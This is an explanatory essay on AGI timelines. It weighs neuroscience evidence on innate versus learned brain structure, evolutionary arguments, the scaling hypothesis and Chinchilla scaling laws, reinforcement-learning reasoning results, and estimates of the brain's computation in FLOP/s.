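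Byrnes puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody really knows. That is late for someone who is more optimistic than almost anyone about the other obstacles. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, and that researchers will need at most about 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Someone can therefore believe that AGI needs little design, little compute and no cell-level modelling, and still expect to wait decades for the missing idea. Byrnes also rejects the premise that capability depends mainly on size and training, at least for language models, which he thinks will never scale to superintelligence.

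His date is hard to derive. Suppose we know only that the search began in the mid-1950s and has failed for 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a first success after a run of failures, gives a 26% chance of success in the next 25 years. But if we count research effort instead of years, and the next 25 years contain three times as much research as all the years before them, the rule gives about 75%. His "probably" therefore depends on how fast research grows, or on evidence that researchers are already close. In 2020 Byrnes thought that researchers vaguely understood the algorithms of the neocortex, but he called this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

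### One learning algorithm or many modules

Byrnes's view of the cortex has a long history. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that the cortex has much the same architecture throughout, whether an area deals with sight, sound or touch. Jacob Cannell builds on this in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). His universal learning machine has a prior (a starting preference among possible models of the world), a utility function (which determines what the machine values) and a general learning algorithm. On this hypothesis, the brain has innate machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and it learns everything else.

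Evolved modularity, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, is nearly the opposite view. They describe the mind as many specialised programs for problems such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. If they are right, general intelligence may require many separate designs, and an AI researcher who discovers one will still lack the rest.

Experiments on ferrets are among the best-known evidence for a universal learner. Surgeons operated on newborn ferrets, cutting the usual input to the auditory relay in the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported that this cortex had developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex normally does. A companion study from the same laboratory tested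 whether the animals could see with the rewired cortex. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they showed a light that only the rewired side could process, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

This is strong evidence that the signals a patch of sensory cortex receives largely determine what it learns to do. Studies of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes support the same conclusion. Cannell reports that these people process the echoes largely with "visual" cortex. Even Zador, who is sceptical of blank slates, accepts that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

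The ferrets' rewired cortex did not work as well as ordinary visual cortex, though. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may be to blame, but built-in differences between the areas would have the same effect. The operation also swapped one sense for another, so it provides little evidence about the areas people use for planning or abstract thought.

Neuroscientists find the same cortical areas in nearly the same places in every human brain, which Cannell admits looks like evidence for built-in modules. But a universal learner could produce the same pattern if the eyes, ears and skin always send their signals to the same places. Zador reports that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, which is harder to explain this way. Most likely, evolution supplied a rough bias towards faces, and the animal learns individual ones. Such a bias is built in, but it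 is much less than a complete program for recognising faces.

"One learning algorithm" is also an exaggeration for the brain as a whole. Cannell himself divides the brain into six main subsystems, including the basal ganglia, which he compares to a central processor, and a reward system around the amygdala. Novella points out that cortical modules are not just copies, because each has its own connections to other regions and to the body. Galois, a software research company, suggests that AI researchers may overrate the cortex because its even layers look like an artificial neural network. The connections between regions may contain much of the brain's design, even though the uniform tissue makes the learning rule look simple.

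### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain has roughly the number of neurons one would expect of a primate brain its size. If human intelligence needed a large amount of new design, one would expect the brain to look more unusual. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she gives a total of about 86 billion for a human. Chimpanzees have perhaps a third as many. In rodents, by contrast, larger brains have larger neurons, and by her estimate a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

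The short time available for human evolution also supports the forecasters' view that size matters a great deal once the basic design is right. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six million years ago. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he thinks the step from mouse to human may be smaller than the step from AI to mouse.

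Size alone is not enough. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a human. Having more cortical neurons is not enough either. A 2014 study of long-finned pilot whales estimated that their neocortex has around 37 billion neurons, more than the human figure on any usual estimate, and pilot whales have not developed science. Wiring, hands, language or culture must account for some of the difference.

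Primates got larger brains after evolution had been refining the mammalian brain for over a hundred million years. Their success shows that enlarging that design worked, but we don't yet know whether current neural networks have a design equally worth enlarging.

### If blind evolution could do it

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything about brains. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others have argued that engineers, who can plan ahead, should therefore be able to do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, show that this argument needs two more premises: that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and that whatever was not extremely hard for evolution will not be extremely hard for engineers.

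Their main objection is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it did evolve. We would observe our own existence under either hypothesis, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither.

Whether this reasoning is right depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so tails becomes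 a hundred times likelier than heads. Applied to evolution, SIA multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will not want to settle an empirical question in this way.

Under SSA, the useful evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors, because our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became clever on separate branches too. If complex learning were extraordinarily hard to evolve from primitive nervous systems, we would not expect it to have evolved several times on one planet.

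In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. Reaching the level of a crow or an octopus may be easy, but going further may be very hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so clever octopuses don't rule out this third explanation.

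Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that this is not good evidence that the last step to it was hard, because the first species to develop technology tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct. We would therefore probably be alone even if that step were easy.

They also use a model of the timing of evolution. It assumes that intelligence required *n* steps in order, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the Earth remains habitable. Among planets where all the steps succeed in time, the fraction that finish by time *t* in a habitable period *T* is about (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. About half of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did if there were three such steps, a little over 20% if there were seven, and about 1% if there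 were twenty. Earth's timing is therefore evidence against a long series of such steps. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The evidence therefore moderately supports the first extra premise. Shulman and Bostrom say the second needs its own defence, because evolution had resources that engineers lack. Rerunning evolution on computers would take far more compute than Shulman and Bostrom could foresee, so the argument relies on engineers finding better ways to search. The argument also doesn't imply a date for AGI, because a problem can be much easier than a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident and still take researchers a century.

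### The case for innate structure

Zador, like Kurzweil, starts from the small size of the genome, but his conclusion is much less encouraging for builders of general learners. He argues that most animal behaviour is inherited rather than the product of clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks natural selection favours inherited ability over learning, at least where the environment is stable enough.

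When animals do learn, they often do so quickly because the brain already has a suitable framework. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. The capacity to make such maps is innate, and experience fills them in. Artificial networks start with far less built-in structure, which Zador thinks is one reason they need so much data. He cites a system for answering questions about images that was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many answers in her first year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night.

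Zador concludes that "general" intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured much like a brain will match it. He gives the analogy of an aeroplane, which can outfly a bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish. Much of his case depends on what one wants from AGI. Stalking prey and building nests are not cognitive work in the ordinary sense, and a system could do most office jobs without them. Zador also wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since become fluent without anyone designing a language area for them, which is a serious problem for his claim that only a brain-like machine will match human intelligence.

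Zador's weaker claim, that further principles from the brain could help, is better supported. The visual system partly inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image. This design builds in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the field of view, a useful inductive bias that takes only a few lines of code. Zador expects that there are others to discover.

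Zador gives the best reply to the claim that researchers must design all this structure. He suggests that training a network corresponds to evolution as well as learning, and that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for it as supervised learning. A child needs few examples partly because evolution has already shaped her brain. A network starts without that inheritance, so it has to get both the general structure and the particular knowledge from its training data. On this view, its need for more data does not show that its learning rule is worse than a child's, and a developer with enough data may be able to produce through training the structure that brains got from evolution.

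Animals may still benefit from the way they inherit innate structure. It has to be encoded in the genome, whose limited capacity Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, and a few general wiring rules take up less space than many detailed habits. Developers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its connections, including those specific to its old task. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could apparently have been much larger, and Zador suspects that the genome's small size helps brains to generalise. If he is right, networks may continue to need more data than people do, but that would prevent developers from reaching AGI only if they could not supply the data or if larger networks failed to make good use of it.

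## Why might scaling a generic neural network be enough?

If training can do part of what evolution did for animals, a developer might start with a simple network and get the remaining structure from data. The scaling hypothesis is the boldest version of this idea. In *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train bigger and bigger networks. According to Branwen, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on a wide range of tasks and data.

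Branwen was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. Branwen had expected the benefits of size to be shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, but they weren't at GPT-3's 175 billion.

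He contrasted this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributed to DeepMind. On that view, researchers still have to find the right algorithms and reproduce something like a mammalian brain module by module, although each module will improve as it grows. Neuroscience would then be an obvious place to look for those algorithms. If the strong version is right, most of the remaining work is buying computers and gathering data.

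### The Bitter Lesson

A year earlier, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, had made a historical case for a similar conclusion. Sutton claims that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and it can even hold back progress. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on it because they design for the computers they have, and much more computation becomes available within a few years.

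His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but succeeded only when they combined large-scale search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks that build in only convolution and a few similar assumptions.

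These cases are good evidence against copying the way people think they solve a problem. But Sutton's claim only compares kinds of method, and we can't infer from it how capable the winning method will become or when. People also had to invent hidden Markov models (the statistical models used for speech), convolution and self-play, so a sceptic can accept the whole history and still think that AGI needs another general method that nobody has found. All four problems also had a fairly clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript, and much of the work people do has no such measure.

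### What the scaling law predicts

Scaling laws replace the historical pattern with a formula. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

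L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
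- *A* and *α* determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as *N* grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for the limited amount of training.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best choice is to increase both at about the same rate, because the exponents *α* and *β* are about equal. Earlier developers had mostly added parameters. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although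 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who wants a model that takes less compute to run will train a smaller one for longer.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. These are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding *β* had made the errors worse. The published constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and *β* = 0.3658, which imply a ratio of about 20.

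Suppose a developer increases Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens tenfold, to 700 billion and 14 trillion. Training compute rises a hundredfold, from about 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the loss before and after.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal predictor (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 → 0.038 | 0.081 → 0.037 |
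| Loss from limited data | 0.163 → 0.086 | 0.075 → 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 → 1.81 | 1.97 → 1.89 |
| Fall in total loss | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Fall in the part above *E* | 50% | 56% |

A hundred times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 5%. The percentage is small because most of the loss is randomness that no model could remove. On the corrected constants, the extra compute removes more than half of the rest. Small differences per token also add up over a passage. On the same constants, the larger model would typically give a 100-token passage about 6,000 times the probability that Chinchilla gives it.

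The comparison with Gopher shows that a small change in loss can matter. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the formula holds, the hundredfold increase in the table would reduce the loss by more than three times the difference between the two models' losses.

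The formula may not hold that far. The models used to fit it had no more than about 16 billion parameters, and *E* has a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models grows. The broad pattern of slow, fairly regular improvement is much better established than the exact numbers.

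### From better prediction to general ability

A lower loss means that a model predicts the next token better. The scaling hypothesis also depends on lower loss leading to general ability, and Branwen argues that it does because good prediction eventually requires understanding.

Branwen describes a network learning to predict text one character at a time. Its average error is 8 bits per character when it guesses at random. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, learning vocabulary and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning some grammar and which words tend to occur together to about 2. Further gains are harder because the network has to keep track of who is alive in a story, or learn that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. These abilities barely lower the average error. For example, correctly referring to Janelle as "she", rather than guessing the pronoun, lowers it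 by less than 0.02 bits per character. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and argues that a model that matched people on every string of text would have to understand what they understand.

The argument is persuasive for a perfect predictor, but developers never train one. The formula predicts only the average loss, and two networks with the same average could make different mistakes. A network might reduce its loss by memorising more names and dates while its reasoning hardly improved. Branwen admits he never found the argument convincing in advance. As far as anyone knew, learning to reason this way might have required more text than exists, or a different architecture.

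Later evidence also weakens his comparison with human performance. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far below human level in general. A model can evidently make up for poor reasoning with superhuman knowledge of which words tend to follow which. A human-level average is therefore no sign of AGI, though this doesn't refute the claim about matching people on every string.

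Experiments on the relationship between loss and ability have given mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over at least part of the range. Scale can improve more than 39% of the tasks, because a sudden jump is also an improvement. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were done. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one across a wider range of losses.

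Other evidence is more favourable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This held across different sizes and architectures, which makes it less likely that two networks with the same average loss are good at quite different things. The two results are compatible, since loss might determine a model's abilities even if the relationship is too irregular to extrapolate. A forecaster could then be confident that larger models will be more capable without knowing which abilities they will gain.

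Branwen calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but when he asked what such a model could do, he answered, "I don't know." He also believed that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he appears to have calculated one model's loss with base-2 logarithms and the other's with natural ones. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter when measured in the same units. GPT-3's new abilities would then have come with a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought, which makes the case for scaling slightly stronger.

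The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that most of the advance had already happened in the smallest transformers, and that enlarging them mainly "de-noises" abilities they already have. But more reliable performance can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time will complete the whole task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

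### Training on reasoning

Since late 2024, much of the best evidence has come from a different use of compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more compute used on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

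The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make a version called R1-Zero, its researchers took a pretrained language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded it for correct answers and the right format, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% when they sampled many answers and took the most common one. The model also started writing longer solutions and going back to check its steps, although nobody had programmed it to.

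Recent results on the Mathematical Olympiad illustrate Sutton's lesson. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems specialised for formal proof and geometry. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of its general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google still helped the model by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad problems.

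Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. In a 2025 paper, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already knew. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied the same year in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks did produce solutions the original model never found at any number of attempts they tested. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the improvement on first attempts matters for forecasting, because an employer usually can't generate hundreds of answers and pick out the correct one.

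These results make it more plausible that generic networks can learn to reason, which many critics doubted when models only predicted text. But they also mean that a forecaster can no longer treat Hoffmann's formula as a guide to overall progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run can change performance substantially without any increase in pretraining compute.

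The strongest results come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It is less clear how well the method works for legal strategy or hiring decisions. But METR's November 2026 measurements of abilities relevant to AI research show gains outside contests too.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

If networks that nobody designed as brain models develop internal features similar to the brain's, some of the brain's structure may be what any good learner acquires from the same task. That would be another reason not to study the brain first.

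In a 2014 study, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed macaques thousands of images of objects and recorded from inferior temporal cortex, an area at the top of the visual system. They used the activity inside a neural network, which had been trained to recognise objects without any brain data, to predict the activity at each recording site. The network explained about half of the variance that any model could have explained, given the noise in the recordings. Among the many networks they compared, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' activity better.

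In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a similar comparison for language, between 43 language models and brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in one set of brain scans but did much worse on some of the other recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word were generally better at predicting the recordings too. This is in some ways a cleaner test than vision, because the design of convolutional networks was partly based on the visual system, while the design of transformers wasn't based on the brain's language areas.

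However, a model can predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the scans behind the near-perfect result. Earlier researchers had split these scans at random into fitting and test sets, so scans taken close together in time, which resemble one another, often ended up in both sets. With such a split, a trivial model that encoded only closeness in time beat the language models. With a stricter split, the length and position of each sentence, together with simple word meanings, accounted for most of what the language models could predict. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that some untrained networks predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Sentence length and position were enough to explain this on the scans Feghhi's team examined.

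Vision has similar problems. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, but a standard network trained on photographs chose it only 22% of the time. A network can apparently predict a fair amount of brain activity while relying on different features. Scale later removed much of this difference. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a transformer with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time, though nobody had built in a preference for shapes. But Drew Linsley and colleagues found that same year that as networks became very accurate at classifying images, they got worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex.

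The comparisons are therefore weak evidence that networks learn what brains learn, but the scaling hypothesis doesn't require networks to do so. A network could reach AGI with features quite unlike the brain's. Even a close match in sensory or language areas would not show that networks can learn whatever people use to plan a research project.

### How much human design remains?

People chose the transformer's attention mechanism, layers and training method. It replaced earlier networks partly because it made better use of large amounts of compute. Anyone who credits its success to scale therefore has to explain why researchers needed this architecture.

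Branwen answers that older recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, would probably have worked too, and that transformers are mainly more efficient. The finding that models with equal loss have equal ability, whatever their architecture, supports this. But efficiency can affect whether AGI arrives this decade. If an older design needed a thousand times the compute to reach the same loss, developers would have to wait over four years longer, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

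Details can also matter. Lourie and colleagues note that the field took years to settle where a transformer's normalisation layers should go. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a reasonable range, and placing them before each main operation works better as models grow. The researchers also found direct evidence that scale makes design easier, as Kokotajlo supposed. They trained small transformers with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This is a much better test of Kokotajlo's claim than the history of aviation, although it covers only variations on a design that already works.

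The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton within a week that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. Instead of writing rules for recognising a cat, researchers now design an architecture, assemble and label millions of images, and work out how to train the network. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. He also objects that the approach needs far more examples than a person does, that Moore's law is slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

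Brooks's main example was convolution. He thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would increase the compute needed for training by many orders of magnitude. That prediction failed quickly. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer with very little built in about space. Trained on about a million images, it did worse than convolutional networks, but trained on 300 million it did better and used less compute. The advantage of built-in knowledge disappeared once there was enough data, much as Sutton would expect.

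Brooks is right, however, that people still do a lot of the work. The best reply is that this work now carries over from one problem to another. A researcher who improves the transformer improves systems for text, images and code at once, whereas a better theory of phonemes helped only with speech. Sutton's argument also leaves work for researchers, because he wants them to give AI systems methods for making discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered. So the disagreement that matters for timelines is about how many more of these general improvements AGI requires, and neither essay gives a way to estimate this.

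### Borrowed knowledge

Another objection is that language models get their knowledge from people. Books and web pages contain concepts, arguments and explanations that took humanity thousands of years to work out. Learning to reproduce them doesn't show that a network could have discovered them, so its success may be weak evidence that it can go beyond them.

Sutton himself came to a view like this. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen and learn from being wrong. He accepted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the Bitter Lesson. Many people who cite his essay to support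 scaling language models are therefore drawing a conclusion he rejects.

A system that learned its abilities from human writing could still be AGI, and people also learn most of what they know from others. The objection is more serious for work where no text contains the answer, such as original research, and for skills that people rarely write down. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly answers it, because the model learns from which of its own attempts succeed. But this method still starts from a model trained on human text, so it is better described as a mixture of the two approaches than as the kind of learning Sutton has in mind.

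### What each improvement costs

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling works but thinks people underestimate how inefficient it is. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he uses an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Under that law, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

That figure depends on a formula with no minimum loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has a minimum, *E*, which is more than half of Chinchilla's total loss, so no amount of compute could halve that total. With the corrected constants, each halving of the loss above *E* takes roughly 50 times as much compute, or about two and a half years if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Cheaper chips and better methods lower the cost, but a developer who relied on scale alone would soon run out of money, electricity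 or text.

Ord raised a similar concern about reasoning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking time would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending very little on it compared with pretraining. Once the two cost about the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by more than five. His estimate comes from a few charts with unlabelled compute axes, and better training methods could change it. But if it is roughly right, forecasters shouldn't assume that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 will continue at the same cost.

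## How much computation does a brain perform, and does cellular detail change the figure?

Scaling laws predict how much a network will improve with more compute, but not how much compute AGI needs. Forecasters who use biological anchors start from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, a single number that leaves out how the brain is organised.

Two machines with the same FLOP/s can do different things, depending on their programs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the analogy of someone who wants to build a brick bridge but can only study a steel one. They might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but they still wouldn't know the smallest number that would work or how to design the bridge.

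### Two early estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. If the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, a computer that matches it must perform:

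10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up his figure for the retina, 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. In his 1988 book he used a scaling factor of 10,000 as a compromise between the two, which gives 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling by volume alone gives 10¹⁴, the figure Carlsmith reports for him.

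This method has the advantage of measuring useful work, but it assumes that the vision program does everything the retina does and that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, a simple model's predictions had an 80% correlation with retinal cells' responses to a film. The cells' own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85–90%, so the model had little room to improve. But some deep networks that predict the responses of the same type of cell need around 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell or more. A million cells would then need 10¹³ FLOP/s, as much as Moravec estimated for the entire brain.

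Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999 he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. But 200 spikes a second is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire, and most neurons fire far less often. With an average of one spike a second, his method gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is close to Moravec's result.

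### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted it for its own AI forecasts. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** estimate the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- **Functional:** find a program that does the work of one part of the brain and scale up, as Moravec did.
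- **Limit:** use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate the most computation it could be doing.
- **Communication:** measure how much information moves between neurons, and assume that the brain has the same ratio of communication to computation as a computer.

He relies mainly on the mechanistic method, which suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

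The core of the mechanistic method is a short multiplication. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this as one addition, or one FLOP. The estimate is therefore:

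FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each × FLOP per spike

The last column of the table shows how much the answer changes when one input varies and the other two stay at the midpoints of their ranges (on a logarithmic scale).

| Input | Low | High | Resulting FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
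| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| All three together | | | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The FLOP needed per spike is the hardest input to measure and contributes as much uncertainty as the other two inputs combined. Estimates of the firing rate can be checked against the brain's energy use, because spikes take a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. No such check exists for the FLOP per spike. One FLOP covers the simple addition. Another researcher, Rahul Sarpeshkar, allows 40 to capture how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith's figure of 100 leaves some room for anything else.

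The formula also counts computation only when a spike arrives, an assumption that matters even more than those in the table. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second rather than once or less, which raises the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks a well-designed program could skip the idle synapses, but his estimate depends heavily on this.

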